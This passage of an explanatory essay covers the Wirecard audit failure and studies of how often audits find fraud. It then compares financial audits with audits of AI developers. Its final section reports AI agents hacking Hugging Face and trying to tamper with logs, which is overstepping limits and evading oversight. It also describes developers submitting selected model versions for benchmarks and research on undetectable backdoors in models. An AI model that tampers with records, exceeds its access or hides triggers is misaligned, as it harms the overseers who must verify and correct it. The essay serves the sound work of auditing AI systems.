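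The Financial Times was harder to dismiss because it published extracts from Wirecard's internal documents in 2019. One spreadsheet attributed €290 million of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to three partner companies. That was 95% of the group's total, from just over half of its revenue.

The figures for one partner, based in Dubai, were especially strange. It supposedly handled €4.2 billion of payments in 2016 and contributed €173 million of earnings, or about €4.10 for every €100. The group's other payments, worth about €58 billion, earned roughly €132 million, or 23 cents for every €100. An auditor could have calculated these rates from a few company totals, and would then have wanted to know who was paying such high fees.

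The newspaper also tried to contact 34 customers whose names appeared in the partner's figures. Eight had already shut down when their names appeared beside figures for 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that each name was a label for hundreds of real merchants. KPMG later heard that Wirecard's staff kept old names after the original customers left because changing them was too much work. KPMG's own research into the eight companies found that seven might indeed have been defunct or inactive in 2017.

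Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, reacted by protecting Wirecard. In February 2019 it banned new short positions in the company's shares for two months. It later filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists for suspected market manipulation. These actions might have reassured an auditor, even though BaFin had not checked whether the money existed.

### What KPMG could not verify

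In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board, which in German companies oversees management, hired KPMG to investigate the allegations. KPMG's job was to trace transactions back to their origin, which is more than an ordinary audit requires. It was not auditing the accounts and gave no opinion on them.

It spent almost six months on this and received much less than it asked for:

| Question | What KPMG received | What it lacked |
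|---|---|---|
| Did the partners process real payments in 2016–2018? | Partners' statements, screenshots and minutes of meetings | The transaction data |
| Who were the customers? | A list for 2019, with 32 of 33 companies traceable in official registers | The real names for 2016–2018, and the partners' contracts with them |
| Did the trust accounts hold the money in 2016–2018? | The trustee's letters | Any statement or confirmation from the bank |
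| Did they hold it at the end of 2019? | Scans of two banks' confirmations addressed to EY | Replies sent directly to KPMG by the banks' central departments |

Wirecard blamed some of the gaps on other companies. It said the trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered requests. But Wirecard's managers also postponed interviews, delivered some documents months late and said the management board kept no minutes. Nearly everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate. On 22 April 2020, five days before KPMG reported, Wirecard produced a batch of previously missing contract terms. Management never signed the final representation letter KPMG requested.

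One discrepancy should have worried anyone relying on these documents. Wirecard had told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners before 2018, but on 23 April EY gave KPMG minutes of those meetings for 2016 and 2017. There may be an innocent explanation, but KPMG did not give one.

The evidence for the end of 2019 looked much better than the trustee's letters. According to Wirecard, an Asian law firm had taken over as trustee and moved the money to two other banks. The account statements were in the law firm's name and did not mention Wirecard. But when KPMG's investigators visited a branch of one of the banks in March 2020, an employee told them that the money was held for Wirecard. Scanned confirmations from both banks, dated later that month, also named Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners.

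KPMG still did not accept this as conclusive. It wanted replies from the neutral departments that handled such enquiries at both banks, and was told that the pandemic had delayed the replies. By insisting on them, KPMG avoided relying on a branch employee whom somebody might have prepared for the visit.

KPMG's data analysis shows how convincing false or irrelevant records can be. Wirecard supplied more than 200 million records of payments said to have passed through the partners in December 2019. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%. It had so far seen nothing that raised significant doubts about the data's authenticity, though it stressed that its work was unfinished.

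The match showed only that the records agreed with the statements. Someone could have invented the records to fit, or copied real payments that had nothing to do with the partners. KPMG had planned a much better test. It would have asked merchants to confirm a sample of transactions and would have traced the resulting payments into the trust accounts.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the 2016 to 2018 revenues existed. But a week later, Wirecard announced in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the same revenues had "been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. It cited contracts, invoices and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, the same documents that KPMG had considered insufficient for its investigation.

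PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that EY had warned Wirecard that KPMG's special audit lacked context about the partner business and could lead to wrong conclusions. By then, KPMG had spent months failing to find the evidence, and I think EY should have treated that failure as a reason to doubt its own earlier audit opinions.

### The banks' answer

EY was still auditing the 2019 accounts in mid-June 2020 when the two banks, both in the Philippines, told it that the confirmations were false. Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the group's total assets. It said on 22 June that the money was missing, according to a review of German supervision by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money appeared to have entered the country's financial system. Wirecard filed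 for insolvency on 25 June.

The banks blamed junior employees for the false documents. If they were right, a branch visit was close to worthless as evidence, because some of the employees an auditor might have met were helping with the deception. A reply from head office settled the question within days. EY could have sought such a reply from the Singapore bank during any of the three previous audits, although that bank might have required the trustee's consent. A refusal would also have been useful evidence, because it would have left EY unable to verify hundreds of millions of euros and given it a good reason to withhold a clean opinion.

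### EY's defence

EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. When Wambach's findings became public, it again pointed to "collusive acts of fraud" at Wirecard, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*.

Good evidence supports part of this defence. *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents for KPMG special audit* (2022) reports that police found evidence that Wirecard's former chief accountant forged documents in early 2020, which then went to both KPMG and EY. He denied taking part in the wider fraud. By then, anyone trying to deceive EY had forged documents and the help of a trustee and, apparently, some bank employees. Even a careful auditor might have believed the confirmations of March 2020.

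The defence is much weaker for the earlier years, 2016 to 2018. If the Financial Times was right, EY did not ask the bank in those years, so a skilfully forged reply cannot explain why it missed the fraud.

EY also had reasons to look harder. Wambach listed warning signs that it had failed to recognise, including unusually close links with the Asian partners and high, rising margins in a business that added less value than Wirecard's main one. He found no evidence that EY had followed up on questions it had raised earlier. BNN Bloomberg reported that the 2016 audit had raised about 20 issues, some with a substantial effect on the accounts, and that EY signed off anyway.

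Wambach assessed the audits in hindsight. Twenty open issues in a large audit may look routine at the time, and high margins can have innocent explanations. Some politicians also had an interest in blaming EY. Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat on the inquiry, said that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud", but the Daily Herald notes that she was also defending her party colleague Olaf Scholz. Scholz was the finance minister, and his ministry oversaw BaFin.

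The audit regulator, Apas, is harder to accuse of hindsight or party politics, because its task was to compare the audits with the professional rules. It first told prosecutors it suspected that EY might have acted criminally. In 2023 it concluded that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities, and fined five individual auditors. Apas did not have to show that EY knew about the fraud, so the sanctions do not establish that it did.

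### The courts in late 2026

Thousands of investors want compensation from EY, but no court has decided whether EY is liable to them as a group. German law lets a court settle questions common to many investors' claims in a single model case. In February 2025 a Munich court ruled that the claims against EY did not belong in the Wirecard model case, and in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice upheld that ruling, according to *Bundesgerichtshof*. Schebitz (2026) explains in *Wirecard* that the old version of the model-case law did not cover claims against a company's auditor.

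The ruling was about procedure, not the quality of EY's work. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reported that investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling and planned to resume suits that had been on hold. But investors may now have to prove the same facts about the same audits in many separate cases.

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022, along with the former chief accountant and Oliver Bellenhaus, another former executive. Prosecutors accuse Braun and others of recording billions of euros of invented revenue. Braun says he is innocent. He says the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the board member who fled in 2020, diverted the profits without his knowledge. Bellenhaus has confirmed the main points of the charges.

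In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed and no evidence that anybody had diverted its profits, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. He also warned the defendants that the court could confiscate what they had earned from the alleged crimes, almost €39 million in Braun's case.

These remarks show where the judges were leaning, but they are not a verdict. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported on 3 December that the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. The prosecution had not yet made its sentencing demand, and Braun wanted a whole day for his closing statement.

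The difference between Braun's account and the prosecution's matters less for the audit than for the defendants. Whether the trust accounts were empty because there was no business to fund them or because someone stole the profits, the bank's reply would have exposed the problem.

### Germany's reform

Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act, known by its German initials FISG, most of which took effect in July 2021. It changed the rules on how long auditors may serve the same company, how much they can be held liable for, and who checks companies' accounts.

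A company whose securities trade on a regulated market must now change its audit firm after ten years. Before the reform, it could extend this to 20 years by inviting competing bids, or to 24 by appointing a second auditor. The partner responsible for the audit must now hand over after five years instead of seven.

A new firm has no past opinions to defend, and KPMG did reject the trustee's letters that EY had accepted. But KPMG was looking for fraud, and a new auditor doing an ordinary audit might have accepted them too. The ten-year limit would also have come late for Wirecard, since EY had been giving clean opinions for almost a decade when the company collapsed.

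Before the reform, an auditor whose negligence harmed a listed company was liable to it for at most €4 million. The limit is now €16 million for ordinary negligence, and there is no limit for gross negligence. The €16 million limit is still less than 1% of the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard.

Unlimited liability for gross negligence gives audit firms a much stronger reason to be careful. However, the auditor owes this compensation to the company, so investors who sue usually have to rely on general tort law, under which they may need to show that the auditor acted intentionally or with extreme recklessness. The new rule could have made EY's partners more nervous about the trust accounts, but it would not have required them to write to the bank.

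A private panel used to examine companies' accounts first, and it depended on their cooperation. Since January 2022, BaFin has examined the accounts itself. It can demand information from the company and its auditor, and with a court's permission it can search premises and seize documents.

An official with these powers could have discovered that nobody in Germany had a statement from the bank. BaFin would probably have needed help from the authorities in Singapore or the Philippines to get information from the bank itself. It would also have needed the will to investigate Wirecard, and in 2019 it was investigating the company's critics.

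### What AS 2310 would have changed

AS 2310, the confirmation standard the PCAOB adopted in 2023, is the reform that deals most directly with the test missing from EY's audit of Wirecard. It would not have applied to that audit, because Wirecard did not list its shares in the US.

The old US standard generally required auditors to confirm what customers owed, but not cash. The Federal Register (2023) lists a new requirement to confirm cash or check it by directly accessing the holder's records. Auditors cannot skip this step merely because they consider the risk low. For debts owed by customers, they can use other evidence if confirmation is not feasible. The international standard, ISA 505, explains how to confirm balances but does not itself require auditors to confirm cash, so it leaves them more choice.

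Direct access to a bank's records can be better than a confirmation letter because there is no reply for the client to intercept. But the auditor must be sure that the records belong to the bank. If the finance director opens a website and shows the auditor a balance of $40 million, the site could be a fake that the director chose.

The PCAOB also bars the client's internal auditors from choosing which items to confirm, sending the requests or receiving the replies. The board stressed in the release accompanying the standard that the requirements apply to both electronic and paper confirmations (PCAOB, 2023).

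I am less certain that the standard would have exposed Wirecard. An auditor could treat the trustee as the third party holding the cash and accept its letter as sufficient. A more careful auditor would also ask the bank where the trustee claimed to keep the money, because only the bank could confirm that it was there. I think the second reading is clearly right, given that €1 billion was at stake and nobody had vetted the trustee. The standard would have exposed the missing money in 2016 if EY had applied it this way and the bank had answered honestly.

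The auditor could also have asked the trustee to move some of the money to a bank in Germany. A forger cannot fake a payment that another bank receives, but such a payment would have proved only that someone had the amount transferred. In 2018 Wirecard did receive €50 million, purportedly from one of the Asian trust accounts, and its chief accountant allegedly forged documents about that payment. To check that the rest of the money existed, the auditor still had to ask the bank that supposedly held it.

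## How often audits find fraud

Journalists and short sellers questioned Wirecard's business years before EY declined to approve its accounts. Researchers have found that at other companies, too, the outside auditor is seldom the first to expose a fraud. But their counts leave out frauds that nobody discovered and any that an audit prevented or corrected before the company published its accounts.

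### Thefts and tips

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks fraud examiners about the largest case each has recently investigated of someone defrauding their own employer. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips first revealed 43% of them and internal auditors 15%. External auditors first revealed 2%, even though 83% of the organisations had their accounts externally audited.

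Most of these frauds were too small for an external auditor to be responsible for finding them. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and the median loss across the survey was $104,000. That is about 0.05% of annual sales for a manufacturer that sells $200 million a year. Only 6% involved false financial statements, and the median misstatement in those cases was $1 million. The 2% figure covers all types of fraud, so it does not show how often auditors caught false statements.

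The frauds that external auditors found were larger than usual, with a median loss of more than $300,000. They had also lasted longer, 18 months compared with 12 for all cases. This is roughly what one would expect, because external auditors visit periodically and look for material amounts.

The choice of respondents may also understate how often external auditors catch fraud. Most were in-house examiners, and only 2% were external auditors. If an auditor questions a false figure and the company quietly corrects it, a fraud examiner may never hear about it.

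Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically discovered it after 11 months, compared with 17 months at those without one. Of the employees who submitted a useful tip, 71% had received fraud training. About two thirds would have been trained even if training had no effect, because 67% of the organisations trained their employees, but ACFE infers from the 71% that training makes employees more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip.

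### Who exposes fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied cases that mattered more to investors. They started with shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and excluded any that a court had dismissed or the company had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron.

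In about 30% of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The other 152 cases came to light as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Others, including the SEC, law firms and shareholders | About 18% |

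Auditors accounted for 16 cases, about 7% of all 216. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share of the 152 fell to 7% and the journalists' rose to 24%.

These figures are still somewhat unfair to auditors. In about four in ten of the 216 cases, the alleged fraud did not require the company to correct its accounts. For example, shareholders accused the pharmacy chain CVS of hiding how a shortage of pharmacists was affecting its plans to expand. An auditor would have no duty to find that, even after checking every figure in the accounts. The companies also nearly always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may not have been frauds. The share of cases credited to employees may be too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist would get the credit.

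Auditors did better after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with their share of the 152 cases rising from 6% to 24%, but those percentages represent only about seven cases before the Act and nine after it. Several other things changed at almost the same time, including the auditing standard on fraud and the risk that an audit firm would collapse as Andersen did. The data cannot show which change made the difference.

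### What it costs to speak up

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or soon afterwards. When someone else exposed the fraud, about 15% of auditors lost the client, compared with a normal rate of 5% for large companies. The company nearly always ended the relationship. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that these auditors made up for the loss by attracting new clients.

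Audit firms with more fraudulent clients also won less new business, regardless of who exposed the frauds. An auditor who has already approved false accounts therefore has a commercial reason to hope nobody finds out. The risk of being sued for missing the fraud gives the auditor a reason to disclose it, but only if the auditor expects the fraud to come out.

Employees can lose much more. Among those who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identities.

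Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Two employees received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million. The share of shareholder lawsuits that looked frivolous was lower in health care than elsewhere, which suggests that such rewards don't encourage baseless accusations.

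There is less evidence that protecting employees from dismissal leads them to expose fraud. After Sarbanes-Oxley introduced this protection, employees' share of exposures fell from 18% to 13%. The number of cases is small, but the result is not surprising, because employees who keep their jobs may still lose any chance of promotion, and they lose their jobs anyway if the company goes bankrupt.

### The frauds nobody found

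Andersen's collapse gave researchers an unusual chance to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Its clients all had to find new auditors, and after Enron those auditors had good reason to scrutinize them, as did journalists, investors and the companies' own directors. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared Andersen's former clients with other large US companies that had not attracted the same suspicion.

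They counted problems that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. One of their measures was restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. They left out those caused by clerical errors. Another was frauds that an auditor exposed directly, or indirectly by qualifying an opinion. Their published totals and ratios imply these counts:

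| | Former Andersen clients | Other large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 353 | 2,404 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) |
| Frauds exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) |

If both groups misstated their accounts equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's former clients, then 14.4% of the other companies would also have had something to correct. Only 4.9% made corrections, so the chance of detection in normal conditions would be 4.9 ÷ 14.4, or about a third. Combining both measures gives 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

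In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If that is a third of the total, about 10% of large companies were committing fraud (3.4% ÷ 0.33), with a range of 7% to 14%. Auditors had presumably given most of these companies clean opinions, since US listed companies must have their accounts audited.

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because the new auditors and everybody else probably still missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients. But it is a lower bound only if those clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. The evidence on this is reassuring, even though Andersen audited Enron and WorldCom. Its clients did not look worse than other companies on any of eight measures for 1998 to 2000, once the researchers accounted for industry and size. The two groups also did not differ significantly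 in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. But these comparisons relied on known frauds and statistical warning signs, so they cannot rule out that Andersen had let more well-hidden frauds through.

The restatements supply most of the data, but they need not involve fraud. A new auditor can reverse a predecessor's judgement without admitting a mistake of its own, and some of the 51 may have been disagreements that Andersen would have won. When the researchers used only the detection rate for alleged securities frauds (47%), they estimated that about 7% of companies were committing fraud, instead of 10%.

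The estimate has also changed over time. In a 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies committed fraud. Other researchers have used surveys of finance chiefs and statistical models, and most of the results that the 2023 paper cites fall between 10% and 18%. One model, which counts much milder conduct, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The exact detection rate is uncertain, but the Andersen comparison would have to be far off for most frauds to be detected.

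### The executives behind the accounts

Auditors probably miss so much fraud partly because the people running the company are often involved. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 US companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud in enforcement documents issued from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases and the chief financial officer in 65%. It named at least one of them in 89%, up from 83% in an earlier study covering 1987 to 1997. COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies that publishes guidance on internal control, commissioned both studies.

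In the ACFE survey, by contrast, owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds. A warehouse worker can steal stock but usually can't change the company's reported profit. The median fraud in the COSO study was also much larger, at about $12 million.

The 89% covers cases in which the SEC named top executives for "some level of involvement", which may fall short of planning the fraud. Most of the accused neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC also has limited resources and may prefer cases it expects to win or cases against prominent people, so its cases may not be typical of accounting fraud. Even so, the figure is high enough that an auditor who suspects false accounts should not rely on the finance chief to explain them.

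Virtually all of these companies received a clean opinion on their last set of false accounts. The way the researchers chose their cases partly guarantees this result. If an auditor had found the fraud in the draft accounts and insisted on a correction, the company would probably not have published false accounts or appeared in the study.

Between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, 26% of the fraudulent companies changed auditors, twice the rate among similar companies that had not committed fraud. Some managers may have been looking for a more lenient auditor, and some auditors may have left because they were uneasy. A new auditor therefore has good reason to ask why the previous one left.

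### Do audits prevent fraud?

Critics can say the low detection figures show that audits are weak against people who set out to deceive them. Defenders can answer that audits work mainly by preventing fraud, which the figures don't count. If the manufacturer's finance director knows that the auditor will write to the bank, the director may never invent the $4 million. If the auditor finds it in the draft accounts, the company can remove it before investors see it.

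The defenders' argument is plausible but hard to test. In the ACFE survey, organisations with an external audit had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and discovered the fraud three months sooner. However, 91% of organisations with at least 100 employees had an external audit, compared with 51% of smaller ones, and larger organisations tend to have more of every other control too. Organisations with a code of conduct had losses 50% lower than those without, a bigger difference than for audits, but the code itself is unlikely to have had such a large effect. Because every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, the survey cannot show how many frauds audits prevented.

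Dyck and colleagues cite a finding that, after changing auditors, Andersen's smaller former clients reported lower discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends most on managers' accounting choices. This suggests that companies report more cautiously under a stricter auditor, though aggressive accounting is not necessarily fraud.

Auditors' reports on internal control might also warn investors before false accounts come to light. In the few COSO cases where Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley required such a report, auditors said the controls were effective unless the company had already announced a correction to its accounts. But only 61 of the 347 companies issued false accounts for periods after 2002, and fewer still were subject to the rule. Beasley and colleagues concluded that the sample was too small to judge how well auditors spot weak controls, and that their method could not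 measure deterrence.

Audits could prevent enough fraud to justify their cost even if researchers couldn't detect the effect. Dyck and colleagues estimate that reducing the share of large companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would have saved shareholders about $25 billion a year in 2004, more than the $19.9 billion they estimate companies spent each year complying with Sarbanes-Oxley. But their estimate of the share committing fraud ranges from 7% to 14%, so a fall of one percentage point would be far too small to detect.

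The evidence that audits often miss deliberate fraud is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much fraud they prevent. Audits may do both, since the prospect of an audit may stop a hesitant manager but not one determined enough to forge documents. But auditors could have found many of the frauds they missed. After moving to new auditors who had good reason to expect trouble, Andersen's former clients had to correct their accounts about three times as often as other companies.

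## What an AI developer controls in its auditor's evidence

The auditors who took over Andersen's former clients could write to banks, customers and suppliers, which kept their own records. An auditor of an AI developer has far fewer outsiders to ask, and most of the evidence comes from people who work for the developer's senior managers.

A developer creates a model in a training run, in which thousands of computer chips process data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and later adapt some of them for particular uses. An auditor checking a developer's claims would rely on seven main kinds of evidence:

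| Evidence | Who produces it | Who could alter or withhold it | Nearest financial counterpart | Does an outsider hold a matching record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version supplied for testing | Engineers who choose the version and its settings | The developer | Goods that a warehouse manager shows the auditor | Users have the public version; nobody outside has the unreleased ones |
| Test results | The developer's researchers, or testers it hires | Staff who run, select and summarise the tests | The company's own comparison of its ledger with the bank statement | Outside testers, if they tested the same version |
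| Training records | The developer's software and engineers | The developer | The ledger and its supporting invoices | Data suppliers, for what they sold |
| List of training runs | The teams that manage the chips | The developer | The list of journal entries | A cloud company may know how much computing power the developer used |
| Incident logs | Monitoring software and staff | The developer, and sometimes the AI system itself | Records of complaints and suspected fraud | Victims, if the harm reached them |
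| Internal deployments | Teams that use the model in their own work | The developer | Entities left out of the accounts, such as Enron's partnerships | Usually nobody |
| Staff interviews | Employees | Employees, and managers who choose or pressure them | Questions to management and staff | Former employees, if they are free to talk |

An auditor needs to check which version the developer has supplied for testing, because developers usually have more than one. Brundage and colleagues list research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers, any of which may be riskier than the public product. Two copies with identical weights can also behave differently if engineers give them different instructions, filters or tools. An auditor's conclusion could therefore be correct for the version tested but wrong for the company as a whole.

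The list of training runs that a developer gives its auditor may be incomplete. Financial auditors can check a list of journal entries against the account's balance, but AI auditors can check a list of training runs this way only if they know how much computing power the developer used in total. A cloud company that rents chips to the developer might confirm that total, but not what the developer used the chips for. A developer with its own data centres may have little evidence of the total beyond its electricity bills. Brundage and colleagues expect that in less demanding audits, auditors will have to take claims about computing power on trust.

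A developer's incident logs are easier to check when the incident harmed an outside party, because that party may have its own records. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which it could not have done if the agents had never left OpenAI's systems. But investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn what the agents had done on those systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that two of its staff and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had defined the period covered by the incident and that the agents had tried to tamper with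 logs.

Internal deployments leave the least evidence outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitored all internal use of the model with tools and paused any work that did not comply with its new safeguards. The public cannot check this claim by using ChatGPT. An auditor inside the company could check it, but would first need to know which internal projects existed.

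Interviews can fill some of these gaps, as they might have at WorldCom. An engineer might mention a training run missing from the developer's list, if the auditor gets to meet that engineer and the engineer is not afraid of losing their job.

### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

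AiNews reported that Meta described the experimental version as "chat optimized" and one of many it had tried. According to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*, a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

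On Meta's account, the problem with the score was closer to inadequate disclosure than to fabrication. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, The Decoder reported. If so, the results were like a manufacturer's report that shows one subsidiary's sales next to another's costs.

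Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. LMArena let developers see the scores of such versions without publishing them. A later revision of the paper adds that the one model made public after those 27 tests took second place.

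Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

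LMArena disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the advantage from repeated testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as more people voted. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, employs several of the study's authors.

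New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, as LMArena argues, but a developer still gains an advantage by picking the version that best suits the test. LMArena considers this selection good because it helps developers find their best model. An auditor could be misled, however, if the developer reports only the best result or releases a different version from the one tested.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. Arena also marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers may still test several versions privately,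 and Arena shares the results only with them.

The written confirmation has the same weakness as the written representations that managers sign for financial auditors. The new votes are much better evidence, because they concern the model that the public uses. A safety auditor could run a similar check on a public model, but not on one that the company never releases, because there is no public version to compare.

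### A hidden trigger that no efficient test finds

Even an auditor who has the right version of the model may be unable to rule out deliberate tampering. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model to approve or reject loans. They proved that the firm could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application. The model would appear normal to anyone without the key.

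Their proof covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". How far it goes depends on what the auditor can see:

| Auditor's access | Models covered | What no efficient test can do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only submit inputs and read the outputs | Any classifier | Find even one input on which the honest and tampered versions differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
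| Also sees the weights and training data | Models trained by two specific methods that use random features | Tell whether the model is honest or tampered with | Certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve |

A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inefficient test might find the trigger, but it could take too long to be useful to an auditor.

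Testing more inputs does not solve the problem. If an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate for inputs of that kind is below about 0.03%. But a random input would almost never contain the trigger, which the person with the key can add deliberately.

The theorem does not show that any developer has planted such a trigger, or that auditors cannot find ordinary faults. Its implications for the large language models that frontier developers sell are also much weaker if the auditor can see the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof for full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the proof to language models, but only with a cryptographic technique that remains impractical.

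One of the two constructions for full access has another weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than those the key provides. For networks with many layers, they prove that the key does give its owner a large advantage if, among other conditions, the first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change.

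An auditor might also disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one way of doing this, adding random noise to each input. But the auditor must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and too much noise makes the model useless.

The most encouraging result for auditors comes from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), which covers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko proved that an auditor can reconstruct the trigger if they have the model's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, every trigger that worked for the attacker could be reconstructed.

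This helps most against an outsider who slips bad examples into the training data. The developer can also alter the weights or the training process directly, which Kaneko's proof does not cover. An auditor who does not know that a trigger exists is unlikely to have examples of it.

### Where the comparison with accounts fails

Double-entry bookkeeping makes a financial lie harder to maintain. A company that records a false sale must also record matching cash or customer debt, which gives the auditor a second figure to check. But if an AI developer overstates how often its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, no other figure in the system card has to change.

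Accounting rules tell companies when to record a sale, while AI developers largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as a safe answer. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because its policies, test questions and grading methods change over time. Even within one card, an older model's scores may come from a later version than the one OpenAI originally tested.

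AI auditors have no settled threshold for materiality. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks in one internal test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in content the model reads. If the true figure were 99.69%, the error would be only a tenth of a percentage point, but the model would fail about 50% more often than reported. Whether that is material depends on how many attacks the model faces and how much damage each could do, whereas a financial auditor can add up misstatements in dollars.

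On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the model's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. It disclosed the change in a log at the top of the card. When a listed company corrects its published accounts, accounting rules help investors judge how serious the error was, but readers of the card had no such rules.

### Models that recognise a test

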